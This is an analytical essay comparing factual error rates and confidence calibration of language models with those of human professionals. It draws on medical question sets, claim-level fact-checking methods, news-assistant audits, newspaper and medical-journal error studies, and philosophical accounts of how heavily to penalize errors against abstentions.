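A doctor sometimes has to recognize that none of the available answers is right, or that the information given is not enough to answer. Griot and colleagues (2025) tested models on this with a question set called MetaMedQA. According to *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026), they found that models could do well on standard medical questions yet fail to identify missing answers, unanswerable questions and gaps in their own knowledge. They concluded that models lacked essential metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking.

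*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) gave 1,373 MetaMedQA questions to a small older model and a much stronger recent one.

| Measure | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| Brier score | 0.318 | 0.112 |
| AUROC | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Missing answers recognized | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Unknown or unanswerable questions recognized | 25.9% | 56.2% |

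GPT-5.5 was much better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but it failed to detect about a third of the missing answers and over 40% of the unanswerable questions. Its low Brier score comes mostly from its accuracy, which was 84.9%. Stating 84.9% confidence in every answer would have scored 0.128, and varying its confidence improved on that by only 13%.

Nazzal disputes the conclusion that models lack metacognition, using 45 invented cases in which a patient has either Alzheimer-type decline or cognitive problems caused by depression, each presented in three versions of the prompt. GPT-4.1 nano was less confident when the evidence was weak or incomplete, and its AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.58 on MetaMedQA. The result is based on only seven errors among 108 answers. Five were in cases with moderate evidence for Alzheimer's and some conflicting signs. In those cases, the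 model was right 44% of the time but 73% confident.

How well a model's confidence tracks its accuracy depends on the subject. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) found that, across 33 models on the academic test MMLU, stated confidence was most informative for applied professional knowledge and least informative for formal reasoning and natural science. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 medical specialties and found that the average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.04 for skin conditions to 0.14 for social and preventive medicine. A hospital therefore couldn't safely use the same confidence threshold in every department.

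These newer medical studies report no results for doctors, so they can't show whether a doctor would notice more of the missing answers.

### Whether the human advantage has lasted

Across these studies, people and models both tend to be overconfident, and knowing more doesn't guarantee better self-judgment. In the study by Boie and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was slightly better calibrated than GPT-5, although GPT-5 was more accurate. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don’t Know?* (2025) tested five leading models on 300 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. The models' accuracy ranged only from 64% to 69%, but the largest calibration error was three times the smallest.

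The studies disagree about whether more reasoning improves calibration. More reasoning was associated with better calibration in the tests by Michael and colleagues, and GPT-5 did worst on ConfidenceBench at its lowest reasoning setting. On the prediction-market questions, however, the highest reasoning setting made GPT-5.2's calibration worse.

In 2025, the only people clearly better than models at knowing when they were right were skilled quiz players, and they were compared with models that were already aging. The average online participants in Cash and colleagues' study had no clear lead, and people and models nearly tied on ConfidenceBench. It therefore seems doubtful that people in general are better at this than current models, but there is much less evidence about specialists in their own fields.

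A specialist might still judge the reliability of her answers better than a model judges its own. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) found that a model's estimate of a question's difficulty predicted another model's performance about as well as it predicted the model's own. This suggests that models recognize questions that are hard in general, which helps them decline those questions but not ones about facts that a particular model has learned badly. People can also use their experience of answering, such as how easily a name came to mind. Cash and colleagues think that chatbots lack this kind of cue.

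Models' confidence can also be inconsistent. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) had models rate each of four competing answers separately. The ratings should add up to 100%, but they totaled between 135% and 243% when the user had proposed the answers, and between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared to be the model's own. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a narrow test of guessing authors' ages, found that for five of six leading models, stated confidence did not indicate which answers were right.

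Yet some current models are clearly better than chance at choosing which answers to withhold. On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Argon answered about 48% of the questions correctly and 2% incorrectly, and gave no definite answer to most of the rest. If it had withheld answers at random, the withheld answers would have been about as accurate as the ones it gave, and it could have answered roughly 96% of all the questions correctly, far more than any model has scored on that test. It is unknown whether specialists would choose as well on the same questions.

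## Error rates in texts written by models and by professionals

The writer of a biography or a news story chooses what to assert, whereas someone taking a quiz is given the questions. A writer who doesn't know a birth date can leave it out, and nobody records an abstention. Coverage and accuracy can't be calculated without a list of questions, but researchers can still measure per-claim error by splitting a text into claims and checking each one.

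### Splitting a text into claims

In *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), three AI systems wrote biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. A model split each biography into claims, which were short sentences with one piece of information each, and people corrected the splits. Other people then marked each claim as supported by English Wikipedia, unsupported or irrelevant. Marking whole sentences would have been too coarse because about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

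The FActScore is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, excluding biographies that a system declined to write. Irrelevant claims count as failures in this score, so the last column of the table is calculated without them.

| System | Declined | Claims per biography | FActScore | Unsupported, of relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 0.5% | 26 | 42.5% | 51% |
| ChatGPT | 14.2% | 35 | 58.3% | 35% |
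| Perplexity AI (with search) | 9.3% | 41 | 71.5% | 15% |

An unsupported claim isn't always false. When Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported claims, they found that 13 each contradicted a single sentence in Wikipedia. Others were opinions copied from a source, or details that Wikipedia didn't mention, such as an actor's donations to charity. Three were labeling mistakes, and in one case Wikipedia was wrong.

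Wikipedia supported about 80% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies of the most frequently mentioned people, but only 16% of those in its biographies of the most obscure. Claims near the end of a biography were also less reliable than those at the start, so tests with short answers may miss errors that appear in longer texts.

Min and colleagues then used an automatic checker to score biographies of 500 more people, written by 12 models and by humans. The human-written biographies scored well above those from every model. But they came from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and the checker compared them with Wikipedia, so their high score is weak evidence of how often human biographers make mistakes.

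Later checkers search more widely. SAFE, released in 2024 with the LongFact question set, uses a language model and Google Search (*HalluLens*, 2025). The model splits an answer into claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone. For example, "She was born there in 1867" might become "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867". The model then writes a search query, reads the results, searches again if necessary, and decides whether the results support the claim. Huang and Chen (2024), in *FactAlign*, built a checker with the same basic steps.

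Huang and Chen's version of SAFE searched Wikipedia instead of Google. Its counts correlated with the original's at 0.93 for supported claims but 0.82 for unsupported ones. Changing the checker can therefore change a measured error rate more than it changes the number of facts credited to a writer.

Checking also takes time and money. *VeriFastScore* (2025) found that one such checker took about 60 model calls and searches, or 100 seconds, to check an average answer, which had 14 sentences and 23 claims. Min and colleagues paid about $4 per biography for human checking.

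### F1@K and the length of an answer

A writer can get a perfect FActScore by making one claim that is certain to be true. LongFact's measure, F1@K, therefore also rewards the number of supported claims, up to a target K. *VERISCORE* (2024) gives the formula:

precision = supported claims ÷ all claims

recall = supported claims ÷ K, with a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

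Suppose a careful writer makes 20 claims, 19 of them supported, and a loose writer makes 80 claims, 60 of them supported. The careful writer's precision is 95% and the loose writer's is 75%.

| Target K | Careful answer | Loose answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| 178 | 0.19 | 0.47 |

The careful answer scores higher than the loose one up to K = 24, and lower from K = 25. Until an answer reaches the target, the formula simplifies to 2 × supported claims ÷ (K + all claims), which has the same form as SimpleQA's F-score and encourages guessing in the same way. At K = 64, the careful writer could expect to raise their score by adding claims with only a 23% chance of being supported, which is just over half their current score.

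Penalizing wrong claims makes a target length unnecessary. The loose answer has 41 more supported claims and 19 more unsupported ones. If each supported claim earns one point, the loose answer scores higher as long as the penalty for each unsupported claim is less than about 2.2 points (41/19).

The same reversal occurs with real models. In LongFact results that *HalluLens* quotes, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but its F1@64 was 73.5, compared with 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo. Those figures imply that Haiku typically gave about 39 supported claims out of 42, and GPT-4 Turbo about 93 out of 103. GPT-4 Turbo's F1 score fell to 66.4 when K was 178.

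Researchers disagree about how to set K, the number of claims an answer needs for full recall. *VERISCORE* uses the median number of claims in the tested models' answers on a topic, so adding wordier models to the comparison lowers the scores of brief ones. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses GPT-5 as the checker, uses the median number of supported claims instead. Huang and Chen also count unsupported claims toward recall, so a writer can reach full recall partly with falsehoods. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) argues that no such median shows how many claims a complete answer needs. It reports precision and the number of supported claims separately, so readers can decide how to weigh them.

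### WikiCrow and Wikipedia

Skarlinski and colleagues directly compared AI and human prose by having their system, WikiCrow, write encyclopedia articles about human genes. WikiCrow sends PaperQA2 four queries about a gene's structure, function, interactions and medical significance, and GPT-4 Turbo adds an overview.

The team sampled 500 statements from Wikipedia articles on 240 genes and paired each with a random statement from WikiCrow's article on the same gene. They removed formatting and replaced citations with random numbers to hide where each statement came from. Four outside experts received shuffled lists and checked whether the cited literature supported each statement. They completed 375 gradings.

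| Result | WikiCrow | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Statements with a valid grade | 171 | 169 |
| Cited and supported | 83.0% | 61.5% |
| No citation | 3.5% | 13.6% |
| Cited but unsupported | 13.5% | 24.9% |
| Unsupported, of cited statements | 13.9% | 28.8% |

WikiCrow didn't achieve this by writing less. Its articles averaged 1,219 words, compared with 890 for Wikipedia's.

The graders judged statements only against their citations, so a true statement with the wrong reference counted as unsupported. The team later sorted the unsupported statements by type of error. Twelve of WikiCrow's (about 7% of its graded statements) and 26 of Wikipedia's (about 15%) contradicted their sources, went beyond them or had no support in any of them. Another 10 of WikiCrow's and 16 of Wikipedia's had the wrong reference, but another source in the article probably supported them. Only the difference in the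 first category was statistically significant.

Two or more experts graded 40 of the statements and agreed on 31. As long as the experts couldn't recognize AI prose, random grading mistakes would tend to hide a difference between the two encyclopedias, so the result is fairly good evidence that WikiCrow's gene articles were better supported than Wikipedia's.

The comparison with Wikipedia is weaker evidence about experts, because volunteers write Wikipedia and its articles about individual genes get little attention. A review article by a specialist in the gene would be a harder test. The result also depends on PaperQA2's literature search, and Skarlinski and colleagues expected GPT-4 alone to invent facts at a high rate.

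WikiCrow could also cover more genes than Wikipedia. Of 19,255 human protein-coding genes, only 3,639 had a Wikipedia article longer than a stub. But the experts didn't grade articles on the other genes, which may have less literature to summarize.

*Epistemic Substitution* (2025) matched 1,000 articles from Grokipedia, xAI's AI-generated encyclopedia, with heavily edited Wikipedia articles and, in September 2026, added 200 pairs on core topics. In both sets, Grokipedia had fewer citations per 1,000 words than Wikipedia and relied less on academic and news sources. In 88% of the core-topic pairs, the Grokipedia article had a lower share of academic sources.

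These results describe sourcing, and an article with few academic references can still be accurate. PolitiFact found that Grokipedia had copied Wikipedia's article on the singer Feist and added that her father died in May 2021. Grokipedia cited a 2017 list of indie rock songs, which doesn't mention his death and was published while he was still alive. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how common such citations are.

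### News answers from AI assistants

In 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded answers to news questions from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) ran the study with the BBC. Each broadcaster asked the same 30 questions, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", and told the assistants to use its own reporting where possible.

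According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 45% of the 2,709 graded answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers. For example, Gemini answered a question about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute by quoting a satirical radio segment as if it were news. Significant problems with accuracy affected 20% of answers, and 14% lacked important context.

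The 45% average combines very different rates for individual products. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly with sourcing, while the other three assistants ranged from 30% to 37%. Rates also varied by question. Leaving sourcing aside, 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake had significant problems, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

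The assistants refused 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), compared with 3% in a BBC study published in February 2025. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with significant problems still fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from refusing more questions.

The journalists didn't grade human answers to the same questions, so the study can't show whether a reporter would have done better. Their employers also have a stake in the result, since the EBU wants publishers to have more control over how AI companies use their work.

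Two later tests found fewer problems with chatbots repeating false stories. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that NPR and the company NewsGuard asked about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines at not repeating them uncritically, but AI summaries above search results did worse.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading models 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* says that no model repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive political questions. But some gave outdated figures as current, or described rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Neither test repeats the EBU's method, so they can't show how its 20% figure for accuracy has changed.

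### Errors in newspapers

Journalism researchers have measured newspaper errors since the 1930s by asking the people in a story whether it is accurate. The largest such study, by Scott Maier of the University of Oregon, appeared in 2005. Maier sent 4,800 articles from 14 newspapers to the people and institutions cited as primary sources, according to Neue Zürcher Zeitung's *More errors in US newspapers* (2006).

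These sources reported an error in 61% of the stories, up from 46% in the first study of this kind about 70 years earlier. Neue Zürcher Zeitung describes all of these errors as factual, but Porlezza and Russ-Mohl explain that the 61% includes subjective complaints. Sources reported factual errors in just under half of the stories. When Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl used the same method in Europe, sources found factual errors in 52% of Italian stories and 60% of Swiss ones.

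In another analysis of US newspapers, Maier assumed that the people in a story were right when they corrected its facts. These people know things that an outside checker doesn't, but they can also be mistaken or want to look better. According to Slate, they identified 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories, or about two per flawed story. The average was about one error per story across all the stories they assessed. If each story contains 50 checkable claims, about 2% of the claims are wrong, even though half of the stories contain a mistake.

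Many of the errors are hard to verify independently. Poynter (2012) reports that the most common errors in the United States and Switzerland were misquotations and inaccurate headlines, while wrong ages and addresses were the rarest. Without a recording, checking a misquotation may mean comparing one person's memory with another's notes.

Newspapers corrected only 23 of the 1,220 flawed stories, less than 2%. Published corrections are therefore a poor measure of how many errors newspapers make, and they may also misrepresent which kinds are common. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) uses corrections to classify human errors and treats them as representative, but people may be more likely to report and correct some kinds of mistakes than others.

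### Errors in medical journals

Medical researchers also misstate what they cite. Reviewers call this a quotation error, even when the author paraphrases the source. In one minor error, an author referred to 42 patients when the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. In a major error, the source doesn't support the claim at all. For example, a statement about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome cited works that never mention the condition.

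Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, combined 28 studies and estimated that 25.4% of all quotations were wrong and 11.9% of all quotations were seriously wrong. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, covered 46 studies and about 32,000 quotations, and estimated that 16.9% were wrong and 8.0% were seriously wrong.

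The two researchers found no trend in medical authors' error rates over time, but when they applied their new method to the original 28 studies, the estimated error rate fell from 25.4% to 17.0%. Many studies had counted the references they checked without counting how often the article used each one. Articles cite each reference about 1.56 times on average, so dividing errors by references gives a higher rate than dividing them by quotations. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* had already made a similar correction, estimating that 14.5% of cited claims in original research articles were inaccurate, compared with 24 errors per 100 references.

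Error rates vary widely between studies. Baethge and Jergas estimate that a new study could find anywhere from 5% to 46% of quotations wrong. Journals with a higher impact factor had somewhat fewer errors. Some studies count a correct claim as an error if the author cites a review article instead of the original research.

An author can quote every source correctly and still make a claim that other research contradicts. Skarlinski and colleagues used PaperQA2 to look for such contradictions in 93 randomly chosen biology papers, each with about 35 claims. The system flagged 2.34 claims per paper, and experts who read its reasoning agreed with 70% of a sample. That leaves about 1.6 contradicted claims per paper, or nearly 5%.

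This isn't an error rate, because the contradicted paper may be right. The system's reasoning may also have swayed the experts. When experts judged a smaller set of claims without seeing that reasoning, they agreed with the system only 60% of the time and with each other 76% of the time.

### Comparing the rates

Professionals make errors even in work they chose to publish. It is harder to tell whether they make more or fewer errors per claim than current models, because studies measure different things.

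| Text | Unit | What counts as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT biographies, 2023 | Relevant claim | Wikipedia doesn't support it | 35% |
| WikiCrow gene articles, 2024 | Cited statement | Its citations don't support it | 14% |
| Wikipedia gene articles, 2024 | Cited statement | Its citations don't support it | 29% |
| AI news answers, 2025 | Whole answer | Significant accuracy problem | 20% |
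| US newspapers, 2005 | Whole story | A person cited reports a factual error | Nearly 50% |
| Medical journals, 1984–2022 | Quotation | The source doesn't support it | 17% |

Only the two rows on gene articles use the same unit and the same test. Longer texts have more chances to contain an error, so the figures for news don't show that AI assistants are more accurate than newspapers. If every claim had an independent 1% chance of being false, whoever made it, an answer with 20 claims would contain at least one error 18% of the time, and a story with 70 claims would about half the time.

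WikiCrow's 14% is close to the 17% for medical journals, but the two were measured differently. A WikiCrow statement may run to several sentences and fails if any of them lacks support, which is stricter than checking one quotation. However, WikiCrow's graders accepted background knowledge that a biology undergraduate would have, even when the source didn't state it. An earlier version of the WikiCrow study checked single sentences with one source each and found lower error rates for both encyclopedias.

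Most of these counts also leave out how serious each error is. FActScore gives every claim equal weight, so an invented criminal conviction lowers a biography's score no more than a wrong release date for a film. In the EBU study, 45% of answers had a problem if minor ones are excluded, and 81% did if they are included. About half of the errors in medical quotations are minor. A model and a professional with the same error rate could therefore do very different amounts of harm.

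Editors or reviewers usually read a newspaper story or journal article before publication, while a chatbot's answer goes straight to the user. Someone deciding which to believe should compare the edited article with the chatbot's unedited answer. To compare the writers, researchers would need to check human drafts or have an editor work on the model's text too.

Professionals also mostly write about subjects they have studied or reported on, whereas users choose what to ask a chatbot. Min and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write about obscure people, an assignment that a human biographer might have turned down. The WikiCrow study controlled for this by comparing articles on the same genes. If anything, its choice of genes favored Wikipedia, because it included only those on which volunteers had already written a substantial article. But the two articles on each gene still contained different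 statements, and one encyclopedia may have kept to facts that were easier to get right.

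## Which measure and which human should define human-level truthfulness

Even if researchers counted people's and models' errors in the same way, they would still have to decide how bad a false answer is compared with a missing one, and which people a model has to match. More measurement can't settle either question. On AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon tie when a wrong answer loses about three times as many points as a right one gains, but researchers can't tell from the scores whether the penalty should be larger or smaller than that.

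### Four views of what to count

Some people put accuracy first because leaving a question unanswered has a downside. A programmer who asks why her code crashes can try a suggested fix in a minute. A wrong suggestion wastes that minute, while a right one may save her an afternoon, so she is better off with a source that guesses than one that declines. A source that always declines is never wrong, but it is useless to her. This view is most convincing when answers are quick to check.

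The main objection to using accuracy is that it counts "I don't know" and a confident falsehood as equal failures, although the falsehood may lead someone to do something harmful. The example of a source that always declines to answer is also a weaker argument for accuracy than it seems, because a test that penalizes errors can still rank that source below a good one.

Others put per-claim reliability first. A patient who reads that two medicines are safe to take together, and who can't check, needs to know how often such answers are true, and accuracy over all questions doesn't measure that. People often consult experts because they can't check the answers themselves. But a source can achieve near-perfect reliability by answering only easy questions, which doesn't help a patient with a hard one.

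A third approach is to set the penalty according to the use. If a wrong fix does the programmer a tenth as much harm as a right one does good, the penalty is 0.1 and she should want any suggestion with more than a 9% chance of working. If a false reassurance would do the patient 50 times as much harm as a true one would do good, she should want only answers that are more than 98% likely to be right. No single ranking of sources can serve both. Of the four models compared earlier at several penalties, Fable 5.2 would suit the programmer best on questions as hard as those in AA-Omniscience. The patient would do better to consult none of them, unless they answered much more cautiously when she told them the stakes.

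This approach is hard to apply fairly because users rarely state the stakes, and a company that chooses the penalty can choose one that favors its own product. Rankings also don't always depend on the penalty, since the panel of ten specialists beats the model at every penalty.

Finally, researchers can publish both coverage and per-claim error and leave the weighing to the reader. For coverage c, per-claim error e and penalty L, the score per question is:

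score = c × [1 − e × (1 + L)]

At a penalty of 1, Nora's coverage of 60% and error rate of 5% give 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54, which is her 54 points out of 100. A whole risk-coverage curve is even more useful because it also shows how a system would do if it declined more or fewer questions. The main objection to using two numbers is that they don't settle which system is better when one has higher coverage and the other has a lower error rate, and a hospital has to choose one system. A curve also describes policies that a system could follow, while its users get only the policy the developer has chosen.

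Publishing both numbers lets each user set the penalty for errors to suit her own use. A claim of human-level truthfulness could then state the penalties for which it holds. In the ten-field example, the model scores higher than one specialist if the penalty for an error is less than 1.84 times the credit for a right answer.

Per-claim reliability still needs its own figure, because even a very large penalty for false claims doesn't rank sources by reliability. Suppose one source makes two claims, one of them false, and another makes 100 claims, two of them false. At any penalty above 97, the first source scores higher, although half of its claims are false.

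### Whether one penalty is correct

William James's 1896 essay *The Will To Believe* answered the mathematician W. K. Clifford, who had written that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. James compared Clifford to a general who would keep his soldiers out of battle forever to spare them one wound. Suspending judgment avoids error but risks missing a truth, and James thought the intellect alone couldn't decide whether error or a missed truth was worse. But where nothing momentous depends on having an answer, as in most of science, he thought people could safely wait for evidence.

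The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) expresses this idea mathematically. A true belief is worth R, a false one −W, and suspending judgment zero. Believing something then has a higher expected value than suspending judgment if one's confidence in it is above W/(R + W). This is the same as the test-taker's threshold, L/(1 + L), if L is W divided by R.

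Suppose two people have the same evidence and are both 65% confident of something. One sets R at 1 and W at 2, which gives a threshold of 67%, so she should suspend judgment. The other sets R at 2 and W at 3, which gives a threshold of 60%, so he should believe it. They differ only in how much an error matters to them.

Logic narrows the choice of measure a little. *Jamesian epistemology formalised* (2015) considers someone who believes both a statement and its negation. Exactly one of these beliefs is true, so together they score R − W, where R is the value of a true belief and W is the penalty for a false one. If R is greater than W, this person scores higher than someone who suspends judgment on both. A test that scores every claim in a text separately has the same weakness if a true claim earns 1 point and a false one loses less than 1, because a writer could gain by asserting both that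 a treaty was signed and that it wasn't.

A penalty above 1 prevents this, but no fixed penalty prevents every inconsistency. In a lottery with 20 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 95% chance of losing. At a penalty of 9, the threshold is 90%, so a speaker should claim of each ticket that it will lose. She scores 19 − 9 = 10 points, even though she knows one of her 20 claims is false.

Isaac Levi's *Gambling with Truth* (1967) treats accepting an answer as a gamble that risks error to gain information. Olsson (2006), in *Potential Answers*, gives a version of Levi's formula for the value of accepting an answer A:

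value = Q(A) − q × M(A)

Q(A) is the probability that the answer is true. M(A) measures how much the answer leaves open, so it is high for vague answers. The number q measures the person's boldness, and if it is zero, she never goes beyond what she already knows. In Olsson's example, a chemist wants to predict whether a liquid will turn red, white or blue. Red has a probability of 90% and white 9%, and each color counts for a third of what an answer can leave open.

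| Answer | Probability | Left open | Value at q = 0.2 | Value at q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 90% | 1/3 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Red or white | 99% | 2/3 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Red, white or blue | 100% | 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The bolder chemist should say "red", and the more cautious one should say "red or white". The two answers tie at a boldness of 0.27, and below 0.03 the chemist should predict nothing. Levi's formula therefore handles vague answers, which a count of right, wrong and declined answers does not.

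Levi limits boldness, q, to at most 1. A contradiction has zero probability and leaves no possibility open, so its value is 0, while declining to predict is worth 1 − q. If q were above 1, a person would rather accept a contradiction than decline to predict. When q is 1, naming one of k equally informative options is better than declining if its probability is above 1/k, which is also the threshold that formula scoring sets in multiple-choice exams. This argument allows any q from 0 to 1, so it doesn't determine a single correct value.

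Levi also kept the aims of science apart from practical ones. According to Olsson's *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi* (2006), Levi thought the same principles of rational choice govern both, but that science has its own values, such as simplicity and explanatory power. Mark Kaplan objects that higher practical stakes can change whether someone knows something. The patient's case doesn't depend on who is right, because Levi's theory concerns what to accept as true, while telling her that two medicines are safe together is an act with practical consequences.

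Pettigrew (2022), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, argues that rationality permits many attitudes to the risk of error, and therefore a wide range of beliefs on the same evidence. His theory covers degrees of belief, for which differences in R and W can't produce that range. Babic (2025), in a review of the same title, explains that the usual accuracy scores, such as the Brier score, make whatever probability a person already holds look best to that person. Pettigrew instead builds attitudes to risk into the rule for choosing initial probabilities before any evidence arrives. The rule ranks each choice's possible outcomes from best to worst and takes a weighted average, and people may differ in how much weight they give to the good ones.

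A simpler version of this rule in *Jamesian epistemology formalised* shows that it can permit belief without evidence. Suppose exactly one of nine hypotheses is true, there is no evidence for any of them, and believing a falsehood is three times as bad as believing a truth is good. Under this version, someone who puts more than three quarters of the weight on the best case should pick one of the nine and believe it, while someone who puts half the weight there should suspend judgment on that hypothesis.

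Schwarz, in *Pettigrew on epistemic risk and the demands of rationality*, objects that Pettigrew's theory sometimes permits too much and sometimes too little. If the first 17 birds people see on an island are green, they should expect the next one to be green too. But on Pettigrew's theory, the most cautious people must start by treating every sequence of colors as equally likely, so they learn nothing about the next bird from the first 17. Bolder people may start with probabilities that make a blue bird likely after 17 green ones. Schwarz also finds it unclear what a person's private weights for truth and error are supposed to represent.

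That last doubt is less serious for a source that answers other people's questions. When a patient is falsely reassured, she suffers most of the harm, so the penalty can represent that harm rather than the speaker's taste for risk. People can choose what they say even if, as Babic objects, they can't choose what they believe, and developers can train a model to decline to answer.

If James and Pettigrew are right, rationality alone doesn't determine one correct penalty for every test. Even someone who thinks that evidence fixes a single rational degree of confidence can accept this, as the example of 65% confidence shows. But there may be a correct penalty for a particular listener if we know how much a wrong answer would harm her, and a developer's willingness to risk errors doesn't justify imposing a lower one on her.

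### Which human

The choice of human can reverse the result of a comparison, just as the penalty can. In ChemExplain, a model that scored 77% would beat the average chemist (73%) but lose to the best (80%). A model that scored 85% would beat all eight chemists overall but fall well short of the one who scored 94% in his own field.

The average person is a reasonable baseline for how much people in general know, but few people would ask a random stranger about a contract. The best individual is a suitable baseline for a contest like *Jeopardy!*, although choosing the top scorer after a short test partly selects for luck. Specialists set a standard that is much harder to meet, as they did for GPT-5.4 on LAB-Bench, and a panel raises it further.

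A professional at work can search, take her time and ask a colleague, so a model compared with her should have search too. If the aim is to compare only memory, neither should have search.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what developers should report about such baselines. They wrote their standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, after consulting 23 experts, but most of it applies equally well here. A report should describe:

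- who the people were and how the researchers recruited them
- their scores, and how their test differed from the model's
- how the researchers got the people to perform as they did
- if there was no human baseline, why not, and what the model's score should be compared with instead

McCaslin and colleagues, citing K. Wei and colleagues (2025; not the SimpleQA group), point out that reports may describe scores as "above human average" without making clear how expert the humans were. For truthfulness, a report would also need to state whether people could decline to answer and what penalty they faced for errors, since a payment scheme like LitQA2's can encourage guessing.

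Many benchmark papers include no human baseline. Among the papers covered by the review *Measuring what Matters* (2025), 146 presented one and 305 did not. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined reports on 101 benchmarks for models that process images as well as text. It found a human baseline in 49, but only one of those stated a time limit for the human participants.

### A claim of surpassing experts

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, describes AI capability as "surpassing human-level performance". One of its examples is GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The best model reached 93% accuracy in 2025, compared with 81.2% for expert validators. Other comparisons in the survey measure models against quite different people.

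| Test | Human baseline | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Expert validators | 81.2% | 93.0% |
| MMMU (college subjects, with images) | Best human expert | 88.6% | 88.2% |
| LongBench v2 (long documents) | Experts with 15 minutes | 53.7% | 57.7% |
| ClockBench (reading clocks) | People, expertise not stated | about 90% | 50.6% |

These scores date from early 2026 or before, so newer models may compare differently with humans. Even with these scores, the comparison depends on which experts are tested and how much time they get. MMMU's best expert still scores slightly higher than the model, but an average expert might not. On LongBench v2, the experts might have outscored the model if they had been given an hour.

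Stanford HAI also converts scores on several tests into percentages of the human baseline so that they fit on one chart. A score of 93% on GPQA Diamond becomes about 115% of the experts' level, and 88.2% on MMMU becomes just under 100% of the best expert's. These percentages aren't directly comparable because the GPQA baseline is the score of a group of experts, while the MMMU baseline is the score of the best individual expert.

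The GPQA result is still strong. The validators answered questions in their own subjects, so together they resemble a panel more than a single scientist answering in every field. If everyone answered every question, the model also made fewer errors per claim, 7% compared with about 19% for the validators.

But the test gives no credit for declining, so it can't show how reliable the experts are when they may decline. Suppose they could, and screened their answers as well as the Haifa students who faced the heavier penalty, giving 81% of their right answers and 10% of their wrong ones. They would answer about 68% of the questions and get about 3% of those wrong, less than half the model's rate. If the model also answered only 68% of the questions, it would roughly match the experts by withholding five of the seven wrong answers it gives per 100 questions. The published accuracy scores are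 consistent with either outcome, so they show that the model gets more right answers than the experts, but not which is more reliable when both may decline.

### Consulting a panel in practice

Comparing a model with a panel of ten specialists can make it look worse than the alternatives its users actually have. Few people can consult such a panel whenever they have a question. Someone with a legal question at midnight will probably choose between a chatbot, a search engine and her own memory, and a model that does worse than the panel may still be the best source available to her.

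People choose whom to ask. They take questions about medicines to a pharmacist and questions about brakes to a mechanic, and a family doctor who is unsure refers the patient to a cardiologist. No single person covers all those fields, but someone who asks the right person each time gets answers much like those of a panel of experts, though with some delay and expense. Comparing a model with one person who must answer every question also assumes a situation that rarely occurs.

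The wait and the fee for reaching an expert can be counted as lower coverage for the panel. Suppose that only a third of the 1,000 questions in the ten-field example, chosen at random, are worth the wait and the fee. The panel then gives about 293 right answers and 7 wrong ones, and leaves the rest unanswered, while the model still gives 700 right and 300 wrong. By the tie formula, the model now does better if the penalty for an error is less than about 1.4 times the credit for a right answer, and the panel does better if the penalty is higher.

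The right human baseline is whatever the model would replace. For someone at home with a question at midnight, that may be her own web search. For a hospital considering a model in place of a cardiologist, it is a cardiologist who can check her records, ask her colleagues and say that she doesn't know.
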